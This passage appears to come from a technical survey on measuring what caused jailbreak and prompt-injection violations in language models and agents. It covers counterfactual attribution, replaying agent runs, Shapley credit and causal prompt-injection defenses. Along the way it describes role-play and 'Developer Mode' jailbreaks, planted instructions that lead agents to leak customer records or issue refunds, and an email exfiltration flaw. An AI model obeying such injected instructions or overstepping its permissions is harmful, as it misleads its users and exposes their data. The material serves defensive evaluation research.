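- The probability stays higher than it would be without the cause, even when we set any of the events along the route to what actually happened.

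If we hold fixed that Turk did not shoot, Corleone's order raises the chance of death from about 0 to 0.45. Adding that Sonny did shoot raises it further, to 0.5, so the order meets both parts. Barzini's order meets the first part if we suppose that Sonny did not shoot. It fails the second because Turk did not shoot, and an order he never carried out does not raise the chance of death.

The second part also excludes routes that fail by chance. In another version of the story, neither gunman shoots and the chief dies of an unrelated heart attack. Philosophers say both attempts "fizzled", and neither order counts as a cause. A jailbreak fizzles when the model answers the request without adopting the role-play.

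Corleone's order has a counterpart in red teaming. Suppose a hypothetical model answers a plain request in 30% of runs. A role-play wrapper stops it from answering in its own voice but makes it answer in character in 20% of runs. The wrapper lowers the violation rate, yet it produced every violation in the runs that used it. So although Maple and colleagues found lower violation rates for some models under attack, the jailbreaks may still have produced the violations that remained.

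### Two routes to a violation

We can now apply these ideas to the main example, in which violations occur in 10% of plain runs and 40% of attack runs. Suppose that a violation can arise in two ways. The baseline route, the model's own tendency to answer, fires with a chance of 0.10 whether or not the attack is present. The attack adds a second route, which fires independently with a chance of 1/3. A violation occurs if either route fires, so the attack arm's rate is

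1 − 0.90 × 2/3 = 0.40

| Routes that fired | Calculation | Share of attack runs | Share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 1/3 × 0.90 | 30.0% | 75% |
| Baseline only | 2/3 × 0.10 | 6.7% | 17% |
| Both | 1/3 × 0.10 | 3.3% | 8% |
| Neither | 2/3 × 0.90 | 60.0% | None |

The attack was needed for 75% of the violations, the ones in which only its route fired. This share equals the excess fraction because the attack never blocks the baseline route in this model.

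In another 17% of the violations, the attack was present and had quadrupled the chance of a violation, but the route by which it causes violations was never activated. The attack played the same role in these cases as Morgana's spell did in the prince's. An evaluator who picks a violation transcript at random therefore has about a one in six chance of picking one to which the attack contributed nothing.

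Both routes were active in the remaining 8% of violations. If both produced the violation, this is overdetermination, and the attack was part of the cause. If the attack route produced it first and stopped the other from doing so, this is preemption, and the attack was the cause. In either case, the attack helped produce 83% of the violations and was necessary for 75%.

The gap widens when the baseline is high. In the earlier example, the model violates its policy in 60% of plain runs and 80% of attack runs, so the attack route would have to fire half of the time. The attack would be needed for only 25% of the violations in attack runs but would help to produce 62.5% of them. For a poorly safeguarded model, the choice between the two claims can determine whether an attack appears responsible for most of these violations.

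### What a black-box evaluator cannot see

The 83% figure assumes two independent routes, but the violation rates fit other mechanisms equally well. Each mechanism in the next table produces violations in 10% of plain runs and 40% of attack runs.

| How the attack works | Violations it helped to produce | Violations it was needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an independent route | 83% | 75% |
| Adds a route that fires only when the baseline route does not | 75% | 75% |
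| Replaces the baseline route, with unrelated random draws | 100% | 90% |
| Replaces the baseline route, with shared random draws | 100% | 75% |

When the attack replaces the baseline route, none of the model's answers under attack come from that route, so the attack produces every violation. If the runs with and without the attack use the same random draws, a quarter of these violations would have happened without the attack, which makes them cases of preemption.

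The rates do give a lower bound on the share of violations that the attack helped to produce. An attack that was needed for a violation also helped to produce it, so this share is at least the lower bound on PN, here 75%. An evaluator who sees only prompts and verdicts cannot tell where between 75% and 100% the true share lies.

More fundamentally, the verdict on a single run depends on which variables we include in the causal model. Halpern discusses an engineer who flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. If the causal model has one variable for which track the train took, the flip did not cause the arrival. If it has separate variables for "the train went left" and "the train went right", we can hold "the train went left" at "no" and put the switch back. The train then takes neither track and doesn't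 arrive, so the flip counts as a cause.

This is awkward for the role-play case. If we treat the model's tendency as a fixed background condition, the wrapper and the switch have the same equations. The wrapper leads the model to produce the violation in character, but without it the model would have produced the violation in its own voice. One could reasonably say that the wrapper changed only how the violation came about.

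Halpern handles the train case by applying the normality restriction described earlier, which rules out a train that does not go left when the switch points left. In the wrapper case, the alternative is a model that refuses the plain request. Refusing is abnormal if "normal" means what the model would have done in this run, but normal if it means what the model should do. The ambiguity that affected the choice of baseline therefore also affects the verdict on preemption.

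Extra variables can also change the verdict on the two pages. If we add variables recording whether page 1 acted alone, page 2 acted alone, or both acted together, each page becomes a full cause, because we can hold the "alone" variables at "no" while removing either page. If we add only the variable for page 2 acting alone, page 1 becomes the sole cause, and page 2 is not even part of a cause. Halpern, who makes this point about a forest fire, considers this sensitivity a strength. In his view, including a mechanism in a model shows that we care about it. However, an evaluator who prefers to blame page 1 can also do so by adding a variable.

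Fenton-Glynn cites the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's requirement that an appropriate causal model must not imply anything false about what would happen under an intervention. An evaluator can check what a causal model implies about the pages by deleting them and rerunning the assistant. The claim that the assistant was about to answer in its own voice is much harder to check from outside. The network computes each token from the whole context at once, so it may contain nothing that corresponds to a separate baseline route.

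### Looking for the route inside the model

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model reasons about staying in character, that is some evidence that the role-play wrapper helped cause the output. But the reasoning is also generated text, and it may omit what mattered or exaggerate an input's importance, as the models in the experiment by Pawar and colleagues seem to have done with jailbreak attempts.

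Interpretability research examines the model's internal activity instead. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) presents LOCA, a method that searches for the smallest set of internal changes that would have made a particular jailbreak fail. LOCA starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers.

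1. **Match the prompts.** LOCA stretches or shrinks the plain request so that each of its tokens lines up with one in the jailbreak.
2. **Rank the possible changes.** A separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, has already split the model's internal state into directions that people can often interpret, such as "harmful request". For every token and direction, LOCA estimates how much closer the model would come to its original refusal if that one value came from the plain request.
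3. **Make the best change.** LOCA copies that value into the jailbreak run and lets the model continue its computation.
4. **Repeat.** It recalculates the estimates, since each change can alter the effect of the next, and continues until the model's first token matches the refusal.

On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, LOCA needed about six changes on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. On a larger Gemma model, LOCA needed about nine and succeeded mainly in the later layers.

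In one case, the Llama model gave instructions for acquiring illegal firearms after a jailbreak prompt told it that it was in a privileged "Developer Mode". Two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a direction that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a direction that responds to harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak had hidden the harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming. In an earlier layer, restoring the refusal took five changes. The last one strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions, and they suspect that they misread what that direction represents.

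LOCA is closer to a causal test than reading the model's reasoning is, because it intervenes on the model and records the result. However, it requires access to the model's internals and measures refusal mainly by the first token, which is sometimes misleading. It also finds one small set of changes that is enough to restore refusal. Other sets might be enough too, so the result does not prove that the jailbreak worked through those particular directions.

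The choice of test cases matters more for attribution. Kumar and Ahuja kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak, and they always took the model's most probable tokens, so the jailbreak was needed in every pair they studied. Preemption arises when the model would have answered both versions, which leaves LOCA no refusal to restore. A different experiment could in principle compare the internal activity behind the two answers to see whether they came about in the same way.

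### The cost of an exact answer

Even with the right variables, applying the modified definition exactly can take too long. AC2 requires finding a set of variables to hold fixed, and the number of candidate sets doubles with each variable. With 20 other variables, there are more than a million sets. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. AC3 adds to the difficulty when a cause is made of several variables, though the two earlier versions of the definition are harder still.

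*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with sampling. Its example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants only and rejects everyone else. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Changing only her credit would not have helped, and neither would changing only her gender, because the bank would then have checked her credit and rejected her for that. But if we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was the cause.

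Their method draws many random sets of variables to hold fixed. For each set, it estimates whether the outcome would persist with the candidate cause in place and whether it would change without it, then averages the results into a score. The method correctly ranks Alice's gender above her credit, but it reverses the order if it holds nothing fixed. In a synthetic test that included overdetermination and preemption, the scores agreed with the exact definition on all ten checks. The method also worked on problems too large for an exhaustive search.

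Sampling can miss a cause that shows up only when a rare combination of variables is held fixed, and in the worst case finding it takes as much computation as trying every set. The method also needs a fitted causal model that can simulate what would have happened. In a simpler setting, *Robot pouring* (2025) applied Fenton-Glynn's definition to a robot that spills while pouring, and used the results to choose actions that would avoid the spill. This required first defining the variables and the causal graph, and then training neural networks to estimate the probabilities. Nobody has a comparable graph of the routes inside a large language model.

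The task is more manageable if the evaluator asks only which passages in the context mattered. Suppose an assistant read ten pages before leaking some records. Testing every combination of deletions 100 times would take 102,300 runs. Deleting only single pages and pairs would take 5,500 runs, and would still show whether two pages were each enough to cause the leak. It would miss the cause if three pages were each enough, because deleting any two would leave the third.

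## Conversation history and agent state

A model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so a message from ten turns earlier can still affect what it writes. When a long conversation ends in a violation, the user's last message is the obvious one to blame because it came just before the harmful reply, but it may be only "please continue".

In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) trained MTAG-Probe, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe and scores how much each of the user's words contributed to the label. They tested it on 182 unsafe conversations by deleting 15% of the user's words. Deletions aimed at the final request changed the label to "safe" in 2.2% of cases. Deleting the highest-scoring words from earlier messages changed it in 35.7%, compared with 11.0% for random deletions. The test didn't measure how the attacked models behaved, but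 the results suggest that most of the evidence of an attack comes before the last message.

An input can also influence later output through the model's own replies, its stored notes and the changes it makes to its environment. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) collects experiments on several of these routes. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Chen and colleagues moved an identically worded wrong claim between a model's own reasoning and text attributed to a user, a tool or a memory store. Changing the source raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. In *ChainSWE* (2026), Jin and colleagues gave coding agents a series of bugs to fix. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each came with a clean copy of the software, but only 36.5% when they worked from the results of earlier repairs.

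Neither experiment involved a jailbreak, but an attack could use the same routes. If a model has written half of a harmful answer, that half will be in its context at the next turn. An agent that copies an attacker's instruction into its notes may follow it in a later session that the attacker never joined.

### Total and direct effects of a turn

In a hypothetical conversation, the first message asks the model to play a character, the model agrees, and a violation follows several exchanges later. To measure what the first message contributed, we replace it with neutral text and compare violation rates. The result depends on what we do with everything after it.

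- **The total effect** is the change in the violation rate when we regenerate all the later turns.
- **The direct effect** is the change when we keep the later turns as recorded and regenerate only the final reply.

Suppose the evaluator runs all four combinations and gets these rates.

| First message | Later turns | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Regenerated | 40% |
| Neutral | Regenerated | 10% |
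| Original | As recorded | 70% |
| Neutral | As recorded | 65% |

The total effect is 30 points and the direct effect is 5. The first message mattered mainly because it changed the rest of the conversation. Once the model had agreed to play the character, removing the message made little difference.

The rates are higher with the recorded turns because the evaluator chose this conversation for its bad ending. Both arms therefore need to either keep the recorded turns or regenerate them. An evaluator who compares the original transcript (70%) with a regenerated neutral conversation (10%) will report an effect of 60 percentage points, twice the true total effect.

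Developers need to know either the total effect or the direct effect, depending on the fix they plan. A filter that blocks the first message on arrival would prevent everything that followed from it, so its benefit depends on the total effect. Software that later deletes suspicious messages from the history but leaves the model's replies in place would remove only the direct effect.

Measuring a direct effect can produce conversations that make no sense. If the first message is replaced with a neutral one, the recorded reply accepts a role that nobody offered, and the model may react to the oddity. Measuring a total effect requires somebody to write the user's later messages. Many experiments keep the recorded user messages and regenerate only the model's replies, which measures something between the two effects. If the model now refuses at the second turn, the recorded third message still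 reads as though it had agreed, whereas a real attacker would try something else. This replay probably makes removing a turn look more protective than it would be against a persistent attacker.

### MTAG-Bench

Subramanian and colleagues used this intermediate kind of replay to build MTAG-Bench, a dataset of 4,167 conversations. In some, an attacking model wrote each message in response to the target model's last reply. In others, models wrote all the user's messages in advance. The main part of the dataset pairs 1,217 attacks with 1,217 harmless conversations. Each harmless conversation has the same scenario as its paired attack but a safe goal, so a method that only detects alarming words will often flag both.

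The researchers looked for the messages responsible for each violation as follows.

1. **Find the violation.** A judge model scores the replies, and the first one it confidently rates unsafe becomes the reference point.
2. **Choose suspects.** The search covers a few user turns, some close to that reply and some earlier, and selected passages within them.
3. **Replace one suspect.** Neutral text takes the place of the turn or passage. One such replacement asks the model to summarize the discussion so far.
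4. **Replay.** The target model writes new replies to the edited conversation, while the user's other messages stay the same.
5. **Compare the scores.** A drop of at least 0.40 in the judge's unsafe score counts as strong evidence against the suspect, and a drop of 0.25 to 0.40 as weak evidence.

The target always picked the most probable next token, and the researchers discarded any trial in which replaying the unedited conversation did not reproduce the original exactly. This keeps random variation from being mistaken for an effect, but the test then covers only one possible continuation of each version of the conversation. A message that raises the chance of a violation from 10% to 40% could show no effect, because the most likely reply might be a refusal either way.

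A separate experiment tested whether the words that MTAG-Probe picked out affected the target models. The researchers deleted the top 15% from each of the 182 unsafe test conversations, then regenerated every reply after the first edit, using three random seeds. They counted only conversations that still ended in an unsafe response when replayed without edits. The deletions made 84.3% of these final responses safe.

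Deleting the same number of words at random made 49.5% of the conversations safe according to one judge and 43.1% according to another. Random deletion can garble a request, and a conversation selected because one replay ended badly may end well when replayed again. Choosing which words to delete therefore accounts for only about 35 to 41 percentage points of the 84.3%. When the researchers checked every reply after the edit instead of only the last, the share of conversations that became safe fell to 55.8% under one judge and 70.4% under the other.

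The two judges also disagreed about how often the attacks succeeded. One rated the final response unsafe in 99 of the 182 unedited replays, and the other in 51, a difference of nearly a factor of two. The 84.3% figure is the same for both, so the benefit of the deletions does not seem to depend on the judge.

MTAG-Probe can attribute a violation only to the user's words. If a retrieved document or one of the model's own replies caused the violation, MTAG-Probe will highlight either the wrong text or nothing.

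### Violations with no decisive passage

In 579 of the 1,217 attacks, the researchers found no single passage whose replacement lowered the unsafe score by at least 0.25. Some of these violations may have had more than one sufficient cause, like the leak caused by two web pages, but this is an inference because Subramanian and colleagues did not test combinations of passages.

If either of two messages were enough on its own to make the model comply, replacing only one would leave the score unchanged, so a test that replaces one passage at a time would miss both.

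Other explanations would produce the same result. Many of the 579 conversations may not contain a violation. Two readers both confirmed the unsafe outcome in 84.2% of the test conversations with a strongly supported passage, but in only 41.9% of those that a model had labeled unsafe and that had no such passage. The influence could also lie in the model's replies, or in many messages that each lower the score slightly. In 21 of the 86 test conversations labeled unsafe but lacking a strongly supported passage, replacing a whole turn had a measurable effect, so the unit of deletion was sometimes too small.

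Deleting messages in pairs would help distinguish duplicate messages from many small influences. Deleting either of two duplicates alone would have no effect, but deleting both would have a large one. Many small influences would instead add up gradually as more messages are deleted. Before running this test, an evaluator should confirm that people agree a violation occurred.

### Redrawing one step of an agent's run

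An agent's run consists of steps, such as calling a tool or reading a file, and each step depends on the earlier ones. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that looks for the step that caused a failure by resampling each one. The tool keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the model choose the current step again from the same context, and lets the run continue to its end. It does this many times for each step and records how often the failure recurs. Anthropic also used resampling to investigate its 2026 cybersecurity incidents, which a later section covers.

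One of Shah's examples is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. In four steps, the agent checks the order, decides to grant the refund, pays it and sends the customer a confirmation. Suppose the evaluator redraws each step 100 times and gets these invented results.

| Step redrawn | Runs that end without a refund |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 60 |
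| 2. Decide to refund | 60 |
| 3. Issue the refund | 0 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 0 |

Redrawing step 1, the order lookup, also redraws every later step, including the decision to refund, so the 60 rescued runs measure a total effect. This is why looking up the order seems to matter as much as deciding to refund. Shah instead picks the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically clear effect, called the point of commitment, which here is step 2. Measuring a step's direct effect would require both branches to share random numbers, which is difficult once their texts diverge, and Shah leaves that problem open.

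Shah validated the method on small artificial models where the answer was known. In a three-step model whose middle step determined the outcome, the method identified that step. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it does not show how well the method works on real agents, whose runs may have no single pivotal step.

Redrawing a step also cannot, by itself, show that an attack caused the outcome, because redraws reveal where chance affected it. If the agent obeyed the hidden instruction every time, every redraw would still end in a refund and the method would find no point of commitment, even though deleting the instruction might prevent every refund. To test the instruction's effect, the evaluator has to remove it, rerun the agent, and compare the results with the unedited redraws. Shah's tool supports this because it can also edit the history or replace what a tool returned.

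Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted real coding agents from points throughout their failed runs to estimate the probability of success from each point. These estimates show where the agent's prospects worsened. For one agent, they ran an average of 331 continuations for each of 47 failures. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started before the search and in none of the 32 started after it.

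Only 17 of the 47 failures had a sharp fall like this, with a single drop accounting for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the agent's chance of success fell gradually over many steps. Suppose it falls from 50% to zero in five equal stages. The point of commitment is the fifth stage, because redrawing it still leads to success 10% of the time, but that stage lowered the chance of success no more than each of the other four did. All twenty redraws of the fifth stage would also fail about 12% of the time, and the method would then pick an earlier stage.

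These experiments concern failed programming tasks. The same procedure would work for violations if the evaluator tracked the probability of a violation instead of the probability of success. An attack that weakens a model's resistance over several turns might then appear as erosion that can't be attributed to any single turn.

### What a transcript cannot show

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a finished transcript cannot show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it, although reading one takes far fewer resources than rerunning an agent hundreds of times. They cite a study of multi-agent systems that found verification failures were a common problem but were also frequent in successful runs.

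They also used 24,000 recorded runs of an agent-safety benchmark to try to learn which channel was most dangerous for delivering malicious content. Among the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% arrived in responses from online services and the rest through local sources such as files and stored memory. That share is close to the 84.6% of the benchmark's classifiable tasks that delivered the content through service responses. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behavior it sought, the odds of success through service responses were 1.15 times those through local sources, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore do not show that either channel is more dangerous.

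Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames an agent's history for its behavior should change that history and continue the run. They describe four kinds of change.

| Change | What the agent sees | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Earlier errors corrected | Whether seeing those errors led to the failure |
| Provenance swap | The same text, attributed to a different source | Whether the apparent author mattered |
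| Placebo history | Inert or idealized content of the same length | Whether the content mattered, beyond the length |
| Counterfactual injection | An error or outdated fact where there was none | Whether that addition can produce the failure |

The provenance swap is particularly relevant to prompt injection. If an agent obeys an instruction in a web page as readily as the same instruction from its user, part of the problem is how it treats sources. If it obeys the instruction only when it appears in the web page, the page's presentation is worth examining.

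Editing only an agent's conversation history doesn't change its environment. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's file, and the evaluator removes the deletion from the transcript. The file is still missing, and the agent may behave strangely when it looks for it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that such a test targets the direct effect of what the agent sees. To measure the total effect of the deletion, the evaluator has to either restart from before it happened or restore the file in addition to editing the transcript.

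### Replay certificates

All these tests assume that the evaluator can restore the agent to an earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring whether the restoration worked and publishing the result, which they call a replay certificate. The certificate reports how often a restored, unedited run agrees with a reference run under the same fixed test procedure.

The researchers show why this is necessary with 24 saved states from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script replaced the model, so the agent's choices could not introduce variation. They restored each state from an exact copy and started the random number generator from the original seed. The resulting run diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

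The saved copies were identical to the original data, but they did not record the live run's position in its random number sequence. A restored run therefore restarted the sequence, and its tool failures occurred at different moments than in the live run. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the mistake, because the five copies of each state matched each other exactly but differed from the live run.

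The divergence never changed the final grade because the script retried each failed tool until it worked. Nobody has measured how much such divergences affect agents controlled by a language model. The effect could be larger for those agents, because a model may change its plan after an unexpected tool failure.

An evaluator needs an exact replay to find out what one particular run would have done. To estimate a violation rate, the evaluator only needs restored runs to behave like live ones on average, which can be checked with repeated runs. This looser standard may be the only feasible one for models that run on a company's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests to one hosted model with the same seed, none of the four responses they could compare matched the original.

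### Asking a model to find the decisive step

Many researchers skip the replay and ask a language model to read the transcript and name the step that went wrong. The usual test is Who&When, a benchmark of 184 recorded failures by systems of cooperating agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, give the benchmark's central definition, which is that the decisive error is the earliest action whose correction could reverse the failure. If no single correction is enough, they choose the action whose correction would reduce the failure most. The definition is counterfactual, but the models being tested never carry out the correction.

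Their accuracy is low. Shah cites a best result of about 14% for identifying the exact step. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 identified it in 15.9% of automatically generated runs, which averaged about nine steps, and in 3.4% of hand-built ones, which averaged about 52. Wang and colleagues' own method raised these figures to 47.6% and 24.1% by having the model map how the steps depend on one another before it answers. The method still simulates the effects of corrections instead of running them.

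A wrong answer on this benchmark means only that the model disagreed with an annotator. Shen and colleagues instead compared judges' answers with measured changes in the agent's chance of success. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, gave 188 answers about the 47 failed runs, and only seven of those answers named the decisive step. The agent's chance of success did not fall at about two thirds of the steps they named. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at five of the ten steps tested.

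Even the replay method recovered the decisive step only 28% of the time in simulations based on the measured runs, mainly because there were often several small drops of similar size. The judges therefore scored low partly because they were asked for one step when the damage had spread over many. But the two GPT-6 judges also found a "first mistake" in eight of ten successful runs. Subramanian and colleagues saw a similar tendency when they asked the attacked models which of the user's messages had led to unsafe behavior. The models named at least one message in 99.3% of the conversations where no message had been identified as evidence.

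Researchers can get reliable labels by causing failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error, so the responsible step is known. However, injected errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) finds that two trained classifiers were about 46 percentage points more accurate on injected failures than on natural ones.

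Another approach is to carry out the proposed correction. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a model suggest three replacements for a step and holds the step responsible if any of them turns failure into success. On three of the four benchmarks, a model predicted the outcome of the replacement instead of running it. The method also has no control, so a step could be blamed when the run would have succeeded on a second try anyway.

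Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add that comparison. A model reads a failed run in a simulated back office and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, checks that every recorded observation recurs exactly, and continues the run five times with the new action and five times with the agent's original action. The score is

success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

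The original action serves as a placebo because it goes through the same restoration and restart. On 62 failures, the best of 13 recent models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though its lead over the others was not statistically reliable. Making a strong model intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. That matters because, according to research that Canale and Soulis cite, always blaming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks but does little better than chance on failures whose decisive step a replay can confirm.

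Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair does not identify the original cause. In the case of the leaked customer records, replacing the assistant's final action with "do not send the email" would prevent the leak every time. But the assistant tried to send the records because of a web page it had read many steps earlier, and the next assistant to read that page could do the same.

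## Dividing credit among several inputs

When the assistant emailed the customer records to a stranger, its context contained a system prompt, an employee's request, a supplier's web page and the results of its own tool calls. Suppose that either cleaning the page or using a stricter system prompt would have prevented the leak. Both inputs then contributed, and the team may want to know how much each mattered. Several methods use reruns to assign each input a share of the credit, but they can give very different answers for the same assistant.

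### Four ways to score an input

All four methods below compare runs in which some inputs are present and neutral text stands in for the others.

- **Removal** replaces one input and keeps the rest. The score is the drop in the violation rate.
- **Addition** starts with neutral text everywhere and restores one input. The score is the rise in the violation rate.
- **The Shapley value**, a method from game theory, restores the inputs one at a time and notes how much the rate rises when each one arrives. The score is the average rise over every possible order.
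- **The degree of responsibility** comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*. It is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other inputs we would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. An input that is not a cause scores 0.

If *v*(*S*) is the violation rate when only the inputs in the set *S* are present, and there are *n* inputs in all, the Shapley value of input *i* is

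φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* arrive before *i*. The inputs' values add up to the total effect, which is the rate with all inputs present minus the rate with none.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the degree of responsibility with elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. Five others would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a degree of 1. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

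Two invented cases show how the methods differ. Each has two inputs, A and B, and we assume that every combination either always or never produces a violation. In the first case either input alone produces a violation, and in the second only both together do.

| Method | Scores for A and B if either is enough | Scores for A and B if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
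| Addition | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Degree of responsibility | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |

Removing one input at a time identifies no cause when either input is enough to produce the harmful output, and adding one at a time identifies none when both are necessary. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit in both cases. It averages over the two orders in which the inputs can arrive. The first to arrive gets all the credit when either is enough, and the last gets it all when both are necessary. Each input is first in one order and last in the other, so its average is one half in both cases. A team that sees only Shapley values therefore cannot tell whether blocking one input would be enough to prevent the output.

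The degree of responsibility does separate the two cases, but it can treat unequal inputs as equal. Suppose a user's jailbreak is enough on its own for a violation, a permissive system prompt and a retrieved page are enough only together, and all three are present. Changing one other input can make any of the three decisive, so each has a degree of ½. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the jailbreak and 1/6 for each of the others. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes the general criticism that the degree depends only on the smallest group of inputs that could change the outcome and ignores how many such groups an input belongs to.

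The degree of responsibility also depends on which alternatives we allow. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her degree is 1 if we may hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, and ½ if we rule that out because his aim is perfect. Similarly, the role-play wrapper discussed earlier has degree 1 if we may hold fixed that the model gave no answer in its own voice, and ½ if we may not.

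Sometimes the evaluator does not know which causal model applies. Chockler and Halpern describe ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a "degree of blame" of 1/10, which is their average responsibility across the situations they considered possible. If an evaluator's logs do not show which of ten pages an assistant opened, the evaluator could average over the pages in the same way.

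### Reporting the whole table

Real inputs usually change how often violations happen, not whether they happen at all. Suppose the team tests the assistant with two system prompts and two versions of the web page, and gets these hypothetical results.

| System prompt | Web page | Runs that leak the records |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Clean | 2% |
| Permissive | Clean | 10% |
| Strict | Hidden instructions | 12% |
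| Permissive | Hidden instructions | 60% |

Together, the permissive prompt and the hidden instructions raise the leak rate by 58 percentage points. Removing the prompt from the combination lowers the rate by 48 points, and removing the instructions lowers it by 50, for a total of 98. Adding the prompt alone raises the rate by 8 points, and adding the instructions alone raises it by 10, for a total of 18. The Shapley values, 28 and 30, add up to 58, but they don't show that 40 of those points appear only when the prompt and the instructions occur together. This matters because it means that fixing either one would prevent most of the leaks.

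Shah tested a Shapley estimator on an artificial agent whose run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The estimator gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step about 0. The sum was 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. The total is below 1 because redrawn steps sometimes go wrong by themselves. If each does so with probability *q*, the total is 1 − *q*², so *q* is 0.3 here. Removal would give each step 0.70 and addition would give each 0.21, so neither pair adds up to 0.91.

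The estimates are accurate, but a reader cannot tell from them that the failure needed both steps. The Shapley values would have been the same if either faulty step alone had been enough to cause the failure and redrawn steps had gone wrong about 5% of the time.

Evaluators should therefore report the full table of combinations where testing them all is practical. Readers can calculate any of the scores from the full table, which they couldn't reconstruct from the scores alone. A system prompt, a user request, a retrieved page and a tool result have 16 combinations, so testing each one 100 times would take 1,600 runs. Longer contexts have too many combinations to test in full, so Shah's tool samples random orders, each paired with its reverse. It reruns a combination every time it comes up, because reusing an earlier result would make the estimates look more certain than they are. Evaluators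 who use sampling can still publish the results for single inputs and for the pairs that seem to interact.

Some cells of the table are hard to fill because a tool result makes little sense if nothing prompted the tool call. As with any baseline, the scores also depend on the neutral text the evaluator chooses for each input.

### Testing a tool call before it runs

Attribution is most urgent for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants a command in an email, web page or other material that an agent reads. Current models cannot perfectly distinguish instructions from data, so the agent may carry out the command with its user's permissions. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract sensitive information by email without the user clicking on anything.

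Many defenses look for text that resembles an attack. Two defenses from early 2026 instead test whether the user's request or the outside text is driving the agent's next tool call.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, which dates from February, use a removal test. It runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file. For the user's request and for each outside passage, the software calculates

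support = [ log P(action | full context) − log P(action | context without this input) ] / length of the action in tokens

A smaller model supplies the probabilities, because many commercial models do not provide theirs. If any outside passage has more support than the user's request, another model rewrites the passage to remove instructions and keep facts. The software also blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the passage, because the agent may already have accepted the false instruction. The agent then chooses again. Without the blanking, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

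Kim and colleagues tested the CausalArmor defense on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, Slack and office work. The benchmark's standard attack succeeded 32.5% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.6% with the defense. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate fell from 5.1% to 0.1%. In a harder benchmark, DoomArena, another model reads the conversation and plants tailored instructions in a shop's product database. The defense cut the success rate of these attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%.

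Like other removal methods, CausalArmor handles duplicate causes poorly, so two pages that each contain the complete instruction may both score near zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the test may miss effects that appear only when several passages change together, and they suggest Shapley-style tests of groups as future work. They also argue that an attacker would struggle to spread an instruction across many passages, because at least one usually has to tell the agent to act. That is plausible for an instruction split into pieces, but it doesn't apply to a complete instruction that appears twice.

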